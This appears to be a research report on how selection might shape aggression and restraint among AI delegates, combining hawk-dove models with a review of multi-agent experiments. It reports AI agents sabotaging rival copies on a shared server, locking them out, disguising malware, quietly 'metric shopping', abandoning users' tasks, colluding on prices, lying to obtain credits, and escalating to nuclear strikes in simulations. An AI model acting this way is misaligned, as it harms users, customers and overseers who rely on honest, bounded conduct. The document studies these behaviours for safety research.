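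Machines that copy themselves slightly faster can take a long time to spread. A machine that makes 1.01 copies with the electricity others use to make 1 needs about 700 generations to grow from one in a thousand to half the population. One that makes 1.5 copies would need only 17, but buyers would notice it much more easily. The model also assumes that machines copy themselves without anyone's approval and that people can only adjust the electricity. Principals who choose which delegates to copy have more control than the people in the model, so it is a poor forecast of human consumption.

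The argument about small deviations still applies to delegates. A delegate that shares the prize in 99 disputes out of 100 and grabs it once, when the other side can't respond, earns 0.02 more per dispute than one that always shares. Another principal who checked fifty of its disputes would find no grab 61% of the time. Better records would catch this delegate, but catching one that grabs once in 1,000 disputes would take records ten times as long.

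### Liability, insurance and refusal to deal

Penalties can select for restraint even if the agents don't understand them. In Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment, a fine of 500 units for a wrong answer did so among agents that didn't know about it, because the market always fined the agent responsible and the fine affected whether that agent survived. An agent needed 80% accuracy to break even. Had the market fined only one wrong answer in four, an agent would have broken even at 20%, and the average agent could have survived at its original accuracy of 37%.

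Legal liability for a delegate's conduct works in much the same way. Suppose a hawk that takes the prize from a dove must pay damages equal to the prize, and the victim collects them in a quarter of cases. If hawks make up a share x of the population, the hawk's lead over the dove falls from 2 − 5x to 1 − 5x, and the stable share of hawks falls from 40% to 20%. If victims collect in half of all cases, hawks disappear. A fine of the same size paid to the state is somewhat weaker, because it takes money from hawks without giving any to doves. If the state collects it in a quarter of cases, the stable share of hawks is 25%.

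These figures depend on the victim knowing who attacked and the attacker being able to pay. A principal is immune to damages if it runs its delegate through a company without assets or if its delegate leaves no trace. Requiring a deposit before a delegate can trade would solve the problem of missing assets, but not that of untraceable attacks.

The effect of liability also depends on who bears it. A principal who is held liable will probably replace one agent, while a liable developer has a reason to change every copy of the model, which removes far more hawks at once. However, a developer that is liable for all fights may prefer to make its agents doves, and hawks can easily invade a market full of doves.

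Liability insurance can weaken the pressure that damages put on hawks. Suppose victims collect in half of all cases, which would eliminate hawks without insurance, but an insurer pays the damages and charges every principal the same premium. The premium then gives hawks no disadvantage relative to doves. Hawks settle at 29%, which is below 40% only because doves still receive compensation. An insurer that bases each premium on the delegate's record puts the cost back on hawks. Insurers also have a financial reason to examine how delegates behave, which many principals lack.

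The simplest sanction is refusing to deal. A dove gets nothing from a hawk, so it loses nothing by turning a known hawk away, while the hawk forgoes a payoff of 4. If doves recognise a quarter of the hawks they meet, the stable share of hawks falls to 25%, and if they recognise half, hawks disappear. Unlike retaliation, refusal does not lower the payoff of the agent that uses it, so selection does not favour agents that leave sanctioning to others.

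Refusing to deal with an aggressive agent restrains it only if it needs the other side's consent. A tenant can walk away from a landlord's delegate, but refusing to deal with a rival does not stop the rival from taking a delivery slot. The party that refuses also needs an alternative. Curhan, one of the researchers behind the negotiation competition, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating however badly the other treats it. A dominant supplier's delegate could therefore remain aggressive in a market where competition has made everyone else polite.

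## How current AI agents behave in conflict

Selection can only spread dispositions that already exist, and most of an AI delegate's dispositions come from how developers train its model. Several of the games above also have two stable outcomes, so the initial mix of agents can decide whether a market ends up peaceful. How today's models act when they conflict with each other is therefore evidence about where selection would begin.

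Developers can change this starting point without meaning to. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson) reports that after Anthropic trained its Claude models to resist hostile agents, Claude began to lie, form illegal cartels, threaten rivals and refuse refunds in Vending Bench Arena, a test in which agents run competing businesses. Anthropic attributed this to the combination of that training and training on business tasks, and the behaviour disappeared when the company left out both for Claude Opus 4.8. One training decision could therefore make a new generation of delegates much more aggressive than the last.

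### Three copies with incompatible tasks

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment with three copies of one Claude model, each on its own virtual machine. All three could reach a fourth machine, which ran server software written in Python. The researchers told each copy to port this software to a different programming language, and none of the copies knew at first that the others existed. The researchers ran 120 four-hour episodes per model.

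Every model produced what Anthropic calls a turf war. The copies quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other while protecting their own work. They shut rivals out of the shared machine, ran programs that kept stopping competing versions, and disguised malicious software as a rival's.

Anthropic counted a conflict as settled by force if one copy locked the others out, by passivity if all but one refused to continue, and by truce if all of them agreed on a way to stop. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the two models of the more capable Mythos class usually settled within two hours. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce.

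The truces began when the copies worked out that they had received conflicting instructions. They left each other messages in shared files and the notes attached to code changes, apologised, removed their malicious programs and asked a human to decide. These conflicts resemble the feud that a mistake can start between two tit-for-tat agents. Each copy had interfered with the others before it knew about them, the others took this for an attack, and the fighting stopped once they agreed on what had happened.

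However, the 98% figure includes some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 in which one copy locked the others out and then reversed this, because those runs count as truces. Anthropic concludes that greater ability doesn't make a model more considerate and can let it use force sooner. The later apology might not matter much to a principal whose agent was locked out for an hour.

In several Mythos 5 episodes, the copies held a tournament to keep whichever version of the software performed best. Like Maynard Smith's coin toss, this replaces the fight with a quick decision that everyone accepts. But the copy working in the language Rust looked for measures that seemed neutral and would probably favour Rust, and warned itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The losers then gave up their users' tasks, although those users had never agreed to a contest.

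A truce leaves at least two of the three tasks undone, but a copy that locks the others out can finish its own. A principal who judged delegates only by whether they completed the job would keep the aggressive copy. Anthropic was testing its own products, and one of its most capable models came out best, though the company reported sabotage by every model.

### Copies that act alike

The agents in these turf wars had identical weights, which did not prevent the conflict and may have made it worse. Anthropic found that copies in the same situation tend to make the same choice, even when they have many options. When thirty agents started work on a computer game at the same moment, 18 of them gave their code branch the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, all the agents settled on one strategy and then defected at the same time, which lowered everyone's earnings. In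 another test, agents shared a system that could process only a limited number of jobs. In one run they sent it 2.4 million requests, and it accepted 117.

This matters for the hawk-dove game because its stable mixture depends on opponents choosing differently. When two agents each escalate 40% of the time and choose independently, 48% of their disputes end with one taking the prize and the other leaving unhurt. Two copies that always made the same choice would never reach this outcome. They would fight in 40% of disputes instead of 16%, and each would earn an average of

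0.4 × (−3) + 0.6 × 2 = 0,

compared with 1.2 for independent agents. Real copies would fall somewhere in between, since they have different instructions and histories, and Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than they did in its tests. Any difference that both copies can see, such as which of them already holds a booking, would also let one yield to the other.

Identical copies of a model can change a market faster than selection can. When half the targets of a first strike can still fight back, a market of retaliators resists preemptors until they exceed 30% of the population. A few preemptors would die out long before reaching that share, but a developer whose model runs a third of all delegates could push preemptors past 30% with a single bad update. Anderson similarly argues from recent incidents that when one copy starts to misbehave in some situation, others in the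 same situation are likely to follow.

Copies can also be restrained at other people's expense. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a pricing game, where sellers with the same costs compete by setting prices and each tries to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct communication, they used a public list of offers to match each other's prices to the penny. This conditional restraint came at customers' expense, but a test that rewarded delegates only for avoiding conflict would give these agents the highest score.

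### Ten agents in a simulated town

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer experiment by the company Emergence AI, set in a simulated town with more than forty locations. Agents could write, vote, trade and make friends, but they could also punch, steal and set fire to buildings. They needed energy to stay alive and could vote to remove one another. The rules prohibited theft, violence, arson and deception. The researchers ran five towns of ten agents each for 15 days, identical except for the models behind the agents. The numbers of offences in the table come from the company's own account.

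| Model | Recorded offences | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 (town ended after about 4 days) |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 (all died within 7 days) |
| All four models mixed | 352 | 3 |

Survival had little to do with aggression here. The GPT-5-mini agents broke almost no rules, but they died because they failed to do what earned energy. In a competition, their restraint would have disappeared with them, even though it did not cause their deaths. The Gemini agents committed offences at an almost steady rate, and all survived. Agents could die only by running out of energy or by a vote, so fighting probably did them little harm, which is the condition under which hawks do well in the hawk-dove game.

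In the mixed town, two Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 offences that Akkil and colleagues count there. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions when they lived only with each other, but in 0.4% in the mixed town. The rate for Claude agents rose from zero to 0.04%. The researchers call this "normative drift", meaning that an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms of those around it. The evidence is much better for Grok than for Claude, whose figure rests on three offences by a single agent in 8,168 actions by two agents. Three offences are a small basis for Emergence AI's claim that the Claude agents "adopted coercive tactics like intimidation and theft", although the count leaves out intimidation.

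Offences in the mixed town rose steeply and then levelled off, by which time seven of the ten agents had died. Those deaths are a simpler explanation for the levelling off than Akkil and colleagues' suggestion that the agents may have developed some restraint of their own.

The peaceful Claude town had the most confirmed lies. In 18 cases an agent told others that it had no credits left, would shut down and needed one credit from each of them, although records showed that it still had credits. The researchers confirmed seven such cases in the mixed town, four among the Grok agents and three among the Gemini agents. They first used a Gemini model to flag suspicious statements, and it may have missed lies by Gemini agents.

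These numbers should be read with caution. Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, describes Emergence as a startup that helps small businesses build AI applications. Emergence ends its own account of the towns by arguing that future AI systems need formally verified safety architectures, so it may gain if readers find ordinary agents alarming. Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and report that the general pattern held, but the published figures come from one run per town, and the agents ran on vendors' cheaper models. The mixed town's total is 352 in one account and 237 in the other, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The researchers did release their prompts and logs, which others can check. Adrian Kosowski, a computer scientist quoted in Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*,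 sees such experiments as a useful source of hypotheses but warns against overinterpreting single runs.

### Scarcity, deadlines and nuclear crises

A very small experiment in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) gives a purer case of fighting over survival. Two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food. Standing still used one unit per step, so both would soon die. The instructions mentioned, among other options, that an agent could share energy or kill another agent and take its energy.

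GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked in 50%. The other five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials. When the researchers added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game", GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped attacking, but Gemini 2.5 Pro still attacked half the time.

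Masumori and Ikegami see this as evidence of a survival instinct that comes from training on human writing. All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests six trials for each condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five trials without the extra sentence and in one with it. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in twelve. The models were also older than those in the other experiments.

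Still, five models stayed peaceful even though an attacker, much like the fig wasps, had almost nothing to lose and roughly doubled its remaining life. Selection for survival in such a world would favour attacking. If most models held back anyway, their restraint must have come from training, and nothing in that world would have protected that restraint from more aggressive competitors.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) simulated conflicts with far higher stakes. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In each turn, both sides chose at the same time from thirty options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced what they would do, and the announcement could be false. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games and threatened a strategic nuclear attack in 76%. No model chose any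 of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly.

Threats seldom worked. After one side took a nuclear step, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time. Retaliators in the evolutionary models don't need to frighten hawks, because hawks that attack them leave fewer copies. If delegates respond to threats as the AI models did, a market could still become peaceful as hawks die out, but only after many damaging fights.

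In scenarios without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was cautious and lost all four games against the other models. With a deadline it won six of eight, and the median of its highest escalation in each game rose from 175 to 900 on a scale that ends at 1,000. A losing side that is about to run out of time has no future to protect by holding back, and the same is true of an agent facing shutdown. Payne acknowledges, though, that the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways.

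The simulation pushed the players towards war. Some scenarios told a leader that its opportunity might not come again, and 86% of games ended in a knockout. Random accidents sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more violent one. These accidents caused two of the three full nuclear wars, both after GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action. Gemini chose the third deliberately.

Payne also let each model play one game against a copy of itself. The two Claude copies used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn, and their game ended by the seventh. The GPT-5.2 copies played for forty turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling. One game per model is weak evidence, but the results fit the idea that copies amplify whatever tendency they share.

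### Hawks, doves, retaliators and preemptors

The conduct in these experiments roughly matches the types in the earlier models, but each match leaves something out.

| Conduct | Nearest type | What the type leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 on the shared server | Hawk | The copies believed the others were obstructing them |
| Mythos 5 on the shared server | Forgiving retaliator | Some copies locked others out before making peace |
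| Copies that gave up on the shared server | Dove | They had often joined in the sabotage first |
| GPT-4o without food | Preemptor | One added sentence mostly stopped the attacks |
| GPT-5.2 in crises without a deadline | Dove | It became a hawk when there was a deadline |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in its own town | Dove or retaliator | Nobody attacked, and some agents lied for credits |

A retaliator that mistakes an accident for an attack looks like a hawk to an observer. To tell them apart, researchers would have to make the first interference clearly deliberate in some trials and clearly accidental in others, then see whether the response changed. The published offence totals for the simulated towns don't separate first attacks from retaliation.

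Doves and retaliators are as hard to distinguish in a peaceful town as they are in the models. The mixed town should have been a better test because two of its agents were very violent. The Claude agents hardly ever used force there, but they could have retaliated by voting against an offender or filing a complaint, so their lack of violence doesn't show that they were doves.

An agent that retaliates also needs to know whom to blame. In a separate test, Anthropic had an agent choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%. In September 2026, Emergence reported a second set of simulations that exposed agents to phishing and misinformation. Barkley writes that in one scenario the agents accepted false information without checking it and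 voted to "kill" another agent. If such agents retaliated, they could easily punish an innocent agent.

The more serious problem is that the types assume fixed behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked in the scarcity experiment, but it threatened strategic nuclear strikes in 64% of its crisis games. GPT-5.2 behaved differently under a deadline, and one sentence changed GPT-4o's behaviour. A disposition in these models is more like a set of responses to circumstances than a hawk's constant readiness to fight, and a copy inherits the whole set. Selection would act on the model's average results, so the same model might spread in a market of long contracts and die out in one with many deadlines. Researchers who test a delegate in only one setting could easily assign it the wrong type.

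### How often such conflicts occur in use

The experiments show what agents can do when researchers put them in a conflict, but not how often they would get into one, because Anthropic gave its three copies incompatible tasks in every episode. The frequency of turf wars in practice depends on both how often such tasks meet and how agents then react. If every clash led to sabotage, a million sessions on shared systems would produce 100 turf wars at a rate of one clash per 10,000 sessions, and 10,000 at a rate of one per 100.

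Anthropic writes that behaviour it had seen in real deployment inspired the experiment, so such clashes probably do happen. But in all three of the prominent recent cases that Anderson reviews, the agents worked together against outsiders. In two, including the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents, they did so without permission. In the third, a hacking group set up and directed a team of Claude agents. Fights between agents may be rarer than collusion, or they may attract less attention, because a firm whose delegate loses to sabotage may notice only that a job failed. Capable delegates of rival principals also still have few places to meet.

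Experimenters also choose settings in which conflict is likely. The copies in Anthropic's experiment had enough control over the shared machine to lock each other out, and four hours to fight. The nuclear crises began with two hostile powers, and the starving agents had no food to find. A model may also act differently when it suspects a test. GPT-4o's response to the word "game" shows that such cues can matter, but it does not show whether real stakes would make an agent more careful or more ruthless.

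Firms that run many agents on shared systems could calculate the missing conflict rate from their own logs. They would need to count how often two agents undid each other's changes or removed each other's access, and in how many sessions the agents could have done so. If the firms also recorded which agent interfered first and whether it had information about the other, they could distinguish accidents from attacks.

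## Experiments that put language-model agents under selection

Since 2024, several research teams have tested which conduct spreads when winners are copied. The experiments with turf wars, simulated towns and nuclear crises could not show this because they did not include copying. Most of the teams use the same method. They describe a game to a language model and ask it for a strategy, often with an instruction about how aggressive to be. The strategies play each other, and the researchers replace low-scoring strategies with copies of high-scoring ones, or with new strategies modelled on them. After many repetitions, they see which kind of strategy has spread.

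### Generosity between strangers

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes one of the first of these experiments, which tested generosity. Twelve agents running on the same model play a donor game, each starting with 10 units. Each round, the agents pair up and one member of each pair decides how much to give up. The other receives twice that amount. Agents swap roles each round and never meet the same partner again, so they can't return a gift directly. But a donor sees what share of its resources the partner gave last time, what share the receiver of that gift had given before that, and so on for up to three rounds. After twelve rounds the six richest agents survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, write their own variations, and replace the other six. The process repeats for ten generations.

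Each agent would stay at 10 units if nobody gave anything, and the average would reach 30,720 if everyone always gave everything. Of the three models' agents, only those using Claude 3.5 Sonnet reliably grew richer over the generations. Gemini 1.5 Flash agents improved little, and GPT-4o agents gave less and less. One GPT-4o strategy from the first generation opened with a gift of 20%, and one from the tenth opened with 6%.

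Even with Claude, cooperation took hold in only three of five runs. In those three, the first generation gave away 50% to 54% of its resources on average, and in the other two it gave 44% and 47%. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation requires initial generosity above a threshold, which would resemble the tipping points in the retaliator models. Five runs are weak evidence for this, because if initial generosity made no difference, the three successful runs would still be the three with the most generous starts one time in ten.

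It is also unclear how much of the change came from selection. Vallinder and Hughes noticed that new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. This bias alone could have changed the populations. The experiment could not rule that out because, unlike Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market, it had no control with randomly chosen survivors.

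In a variant of the game, donors could also spend some of their resources to destroy twice as much of their partner's, the closest thing to an injury in this section's experiments. Gemini agents punished their partners this way in 14% of encounters and became much poorer. Claude agents became richer than in the ordinary game, although they punished only about once in 1,700 encounters. The threat of punishment can deter even when it is rarely carried out, as it does among retaliators that never have to fight, but the difference could also be luck. Selection gave the agents little reason to punish out of spite, because an agent that spends 1 unit to destroy 2 of a partner's falls 0.75 units behind the average of the twelve agents.

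### Aggressive, neutral and cooperative strategies

Other researchers have mostly used the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In the usual version, each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and the other player gets nothing. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write complete strategies for matches of 1,000 rounds. They did this because earlier work had found that models choosing one move at a time miss even simple patterns, such as an opponent copying their moves. A user can also read a written strategy before letting an agent follow it.

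Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies, which the researchers turned into programs. Claude often refused to write aggressive strategies for a story about scientists deciding whether to share their findings, so the researchers changed the story to one about commercial engineering.

Most of the cooperative and neutral programs cooperated in the first round and then roughly copied the other side, as tit-for-tat does. The aggressive ones usually began by defecting. In this report's terms, the population consisted of hawks and retaliators, with hardly any doves. That favours restraint, because in the evolutionary models doves let hawks back into a peaceful population.

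Willis and colleagues then ran a Moran process with twelve agents, four of each attitude, until only one attitude remained. Each agent inherited an attitude and drew one of that attitude's 25 strategies at random for every match. Without errors, aggressive agents took over in 4% to 19% of runs, depending on the model and the prompt, whereas a third would be expected if payoffs made no difference.

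ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies outscored their opponents within a match but lost overall. Against a cooperative strategy they earned 2.09 per round to its 1.55, but two cooperative strategies playing each other earned 3.00 each. However, against an aggressive agent, another aggressive agent earned 1.81 and a cooperative one earned 1.55, so a population made up entirely of aggressive agents was stable. When the researchers started with eight aggressive agents out of twelve, aggression took over in 66% of runs. By the published payoffs, all three types earned about 1.94 per round in that starting population, so selection was very weak at first.

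Drawing strategies at random probably understates the danger, because people in a market could copy the one aggressive prompt that earns the most, while selection in the experiment depends only on the average earnings of 25 strategies. Random draws fit the case of a principal who writes "be aggressive" and lets the model work out the details.

### Newer models and the comparison with drift

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini and two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model received three kinds of prompt. One described the game directly, one disguised it as a real-world situation such as a trade negotiation, and one had the model criticise and rewrite its own strategy. The process ran 500 times for each of the twelve combinations of model and prompt under every set of conditions. In half of the conditions,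 every move had a 10% chance of turning into its opposite.

When the population started out balanced and no agent made errors, cooperative agents won more often than aggressive or neutral agents in ten of the twelve settings. In four of those ten, they led the neutral agents by only one or two percentage points, which is effectively a tie. Cooperative and neutral programs behave almost identically, so the aggressive agents' win rate is more informative.

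| Aggressive agents at the start | Takeovers expected from drift | Takeovers without errors | Takeovers with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 12 | 33% | 2–27%, average 13% | 14–40%, average 29% |
| 8 of 12 | 67% | 12–65%, average 42% | 52–77%, average 65% |

The drift column gives the baseline for the other results. Eight agents out of twelve would take over in 67% of runs even if their behaviour had no effect on their earnings. Aggressive agents won 60% of the runs, which shows that aggression was a slight handicap, although the 60% alone would suggest an advantage.

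With 500 runs, results between roughly 63% and 70% are hard to tell from drift. In the harshest condition, with an aggressive majority and errors, five settings were below that range, five were inside it, and two, both with Gemini 2.5 Flash, were above it at 73% and 77%. So selection rarely helped the aggressive majority, but errors removed most of the disadvantage it had without them.

The feuds between tit-for-tat agents explain part of this. With these payoffs, two strict tit-for-tat agents that sometimes err earn 2.25 per round in the long run, instead of 3. In the 2025 experiment, the payoff of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperative strategies against each other fell from 2.99 to 2.07 with errors, slightly less than strict tit-for-tat would earn. ChatGPT-4o's strategies still earned 2.62, presumably because they forgave more. Willis and colleagues suggest a second reason: errors can hide aggression.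 When nobody makes mistakes, a sudden defection can only be an attempt to exploit, but when mistakes are common, a retaliator has reason to hesitate.

Asking a model to criticise and rewrite its strategies made the aggressive ones more competitive for all four models. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, with an aggressive majority and no errors, takeovers by aggressive agents rose from 12% to 59%. The rewritten aggressive strategies were also milder. Two of the original ones earned 1.00 per round against each other, the payoff for constant mutual defection, while two rewritten ones earned 2.43. A careful principal who asks for an aggressive delegate and then has it improve its plan may end up with something close to a retaliator.

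All 500 runs draw on the same 75 programs, so they reduce the role of chance in the Moran process but not in how the strategies were written. Each company's model also coded its own strategies, so differences between companies may partly be differences in programming. For these reasons, Zúñiga Bolívar treats a model's maker as a good predictor of the outcome but not as its proven cause.

### Larger groups of anonymous users

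*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, a later paper from the King's College London group behind the 2025 study, points in the opposite direction. Its 512 simulated users choose Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini as their assistant and instruct it to be either "Collective" or "Selfish". The assistants play 20 rounds in groups of 4 or 64, seeing only how many members cooperated, not which ones. Users then copy peers who earn more.

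In the public-goods game, each player keeps one unit or contributes it, and the group doubles the contributions and divides them equally. In the collective-risk game, everyone receives 2 units if at least half of the group contributes, and anyone who doesn't contribute keeps 1 more. In the common-pool game, players harvest a shared stock that grows back unless they take too much. For each game, the table shows the share of Collective users after 2,000 generations and the group's total earnings, on a scale from the worst possible result (0%) to the best (100%).

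| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Earnings, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Earnings, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Occasional random changes turn Selfish users into Collective ones as often as the reverse, so under drift alone each side would average 50%. Two of the games end up not far from that in groups of four, but Selfish users clearly win in all three in groups of 64. The 23% in the collective-risk game is almost exactly what a group of 64 would earn if nobody ever contributed.

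Instructions don't always predict behavior. Gemini's Selfish strategies harvest with restraint in small groups, and they make up 41% of the population in the common-pool game where earnings reach 91% of the maximum possible.

### Why the two results differ

Model differences cannot explain the conflicting results, because GPT-5.4 Mini took part in both experiments. In two-player matches, its aggressive strategies took over at most 12% of the balanced runs without errors. In groups of 64, its Selfish strategies made up 65% of the population in the public-goods game and 80% in the collective-risk game. Zúñiga Bolívar also reports that the larger study found worse outcomes with newer models, but the study's May 2026 workshop version compares only three recent models.

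The evidence is strongest for group size, because the 512-user study varied it and kept the models, instructions and copying rule the same. Group size matters because it changes the payoffs. In the public-goods game, a contributor in a group of four gets back half of the unit it contributes, while one in a group of 64 gets back 3%. Withholding a contribution in retaliation lowers every other member's payoff by 0.5 in the small group and by 0.03 in the large one, a loss nobody would notice.

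Another reason the researchers offer is luck in how groups form. When half the population is Collective, a Collective user in a group of four has a one in eight chance that the other three are also Collective, while in a group of 64 an all-Collective group almost never occurs. All-Collective groups do very well, and others copy their members. But the results hardly changed when the researchers had users play 16 games per generation instead of 4, which should even out this luck.

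The effect of anonymity is harder to judge, because anonymity increases with group size. With two players, a count of cooperators is enough to identify a defector. In a group of four, a cooperator who sees that one player defected can't tell which of the other three it was, and in a group of 64 there are 63 possibilities. To separate the effects of anonymity and group size, researchers would have to show individual records to a large group, and none of the experiments in this section did so.

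The share of Collective users in groups of four also depends on the type of game, ranging from 18% to 56%. The 2025 experiment and its successor used a single game, in which each player faced one opponent for 1,000 rounds and could respond to every defection. In theory, retaliators do well under those conditions.

Zúñiga Bolívar suggests that the copying rule may also matter. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* tested one rule a quarter as strong and another four times as strong. In groups of 64, Collective users remained a minority under both, at 23% to 36% with weak copying and 3% to 6% with strong copying. In groups of four, strong copying reduced their share from 40% to 18% in the public-goods game and from 56% to 12% in the common-pool game, but raised it from 18% to 24% in the collective-risk game. The copying rule therefore does not explain the result in large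 groups, but in some small-group games a competitive market could reduce the Collective share well below the figures in the table.

Together, the results fit the view that restraint spreads where agents can retaliate against the specific agent that harmed them. This is usually possible in a dispute between two delegates. When thousands of delegates share one booking system or computing cluster, an aggressive agent's victims may not know which agent to retaliate against.

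### When there may be no next round

Retaliation also requires further rounds of play. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, varied the probability that a match ends after each round. Their models chose every move during play rather than writing strategies in advance. Two agents from Google and two from OpenAI joined twenty agents that followed ten classic rules, such as tit-for-tat. After each of five phases, types that earned more per move than average received more places.

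Two tit-for-tat agents each earn 3 in every round, while a constant defector earns 5 against a tit-for-tat agent in the first round and 1 in each later round. In theory, the defector therefore earns more if the chance of another round is below one half. That chance was 90% or 75% in most of the tournaments and 25% in one.

The results matched the prediction. When another round was likely, both companies' models kept nearly the same numbers. When the chance of another round was 25%, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in only 2% of its moves and grew from 2 agents to 16 out of 24. The other 8 agents played a version of tit-for-tat that opens by defecting. GPT-4o-mini cooperated 96% of the time and had died out by the third phase. But OpenAI's models do not always misjudge short horizons, because GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive when Payne's simulated nuclear crises had a deadline.

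Payne and Alloui-Cros describe the tournaments with a 75% chance of another round as remarkably stable, because in one of them no type gained or lost an agent. Rounding may have produced this. A type with two agents needed earnings about 12% above average to gain a third, so smaller advantages did not change its number of agents. They also ran each tournament only once, so one unusual match could have changed the later phases.

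In the tournament with three companies' models, Payne and Alloui-Cros found that all three cooperated in more than 90% of their moves, including the otherwise ruthless Gemini. They interpret this as a sign that Gemini recognises opponents capable of reciprocity. If so, its aggression depends on its opponents, and a test against simple programs would overstate how aggressive it is toward other capable delegates.

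### Rules under which selection raises cooperation

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, asked what happens when someone changes the rules of the game instead of the agents. Six models played four dilemmas, among them the prisoner's dilemma and a public-goods game for three. Each had instructions to earn as many points as possible for itself. The researchers compared the plain games with versions that had one of these additions:

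- In repetition, the same players meet again, with an 80% chance of another round each time.
- In reputation, players meet a new partner every round and see the partner's record.
- In mediation, players may hand their decision to a third party that announces beforehand how it will act.
- In contracts, players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

Mediators and contracts can both encourage cooperation in a game where two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. A mediator could promise to cooperate for both players if both delegate their decision to it, and to defect for the one who delegates if the other does not. Delegating would then never be worse than defecting, and it would be better when the other player also delegates. A contract could require a lone defector to give the other player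 2. Cooperating would then earn 2 and defecting 1, whatever the other player did.

Tewolde and colleagues simulated selection by starting with equal shares of the six models and letting the shares of models that earned more grow under replicator dynamics. In the table, 0 is the earnings when everyone defects and 1 is the earnings when everyone cooperates.

| Rules | Score with equal shares of the models | Score after selection |
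|---|---|---|
| Plain games | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Selection favored whatever behavior the rules rewarded. In the plain games, it removed the last cooperators, mainly the older GPT-4o. Under the other rules, it removed models that defected at the wrong moment or failed to understand the rules. GPT-4o was again the main loser, this time because it cooperated too little. Under mediation, it scored 0.24 at the start, compared with 0.87 for Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning.

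These results depend on the starting mix of players more than the table suggests. Tewolde and colleagues prove that each rule can support full cooperation, but also note that universal defection remains an equilibrium under all of them. A population that began with mostly poor players might have kept defecting. The rules also require a trusted mediator or someone to enforce the contracts. A marketplace for delegates could provide both, but not to delegates that meet outside it.

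Reputation did worst, at 0.32 when players saw only their partner's own record and 0.23 when they also saw the records of the partner's earlier partners. The error margins overlap, so the extra information may have made no difference. Longer records had helped in the donor game, where shortening them from three rounds to one weakened cooperation among Claude agents. *CoopEval* could not put reputation under selection, because its method needs separate matches between pairs or trios of models. It is therefore still unknown whether a public record helps peaceful delegates spread in the case that most resembles a large market.

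### The size of the stakes

All of the selection experiments state payoffs as specific numbers, and the choice of numbers may affect the results more than theory predicts. Multiplying every payoff by the same positive factor leaves a game's incentives unchanged, and under the replicator equation it changes only how fast the population moves along the same path.

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested whether the size of the payoffs changes how much models cooperate. Each of five models played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against itself, with penalties as payoffs. The researchers multiplied the penalties by factors from 0.01 to 1,000 and ran 10,000 games in five languages. Cooperation changed substantially with the factor, often in opposite directions for different models, so the average across models did not describe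 any of them.

The size of the stakes also changed how the models responded to instructions. When the stakes were so small that no number in the prompt exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more after reading "You are selfish" than after reading "You are cooperative". At larger stakes, Claude and Gemini cooperated more after reading "You are cooperative". Results also varied with the language of the prompt, but part of that difference may come from the wording, because the Arabic and Chinese versions listed penalties but told the players to maximise a reward.

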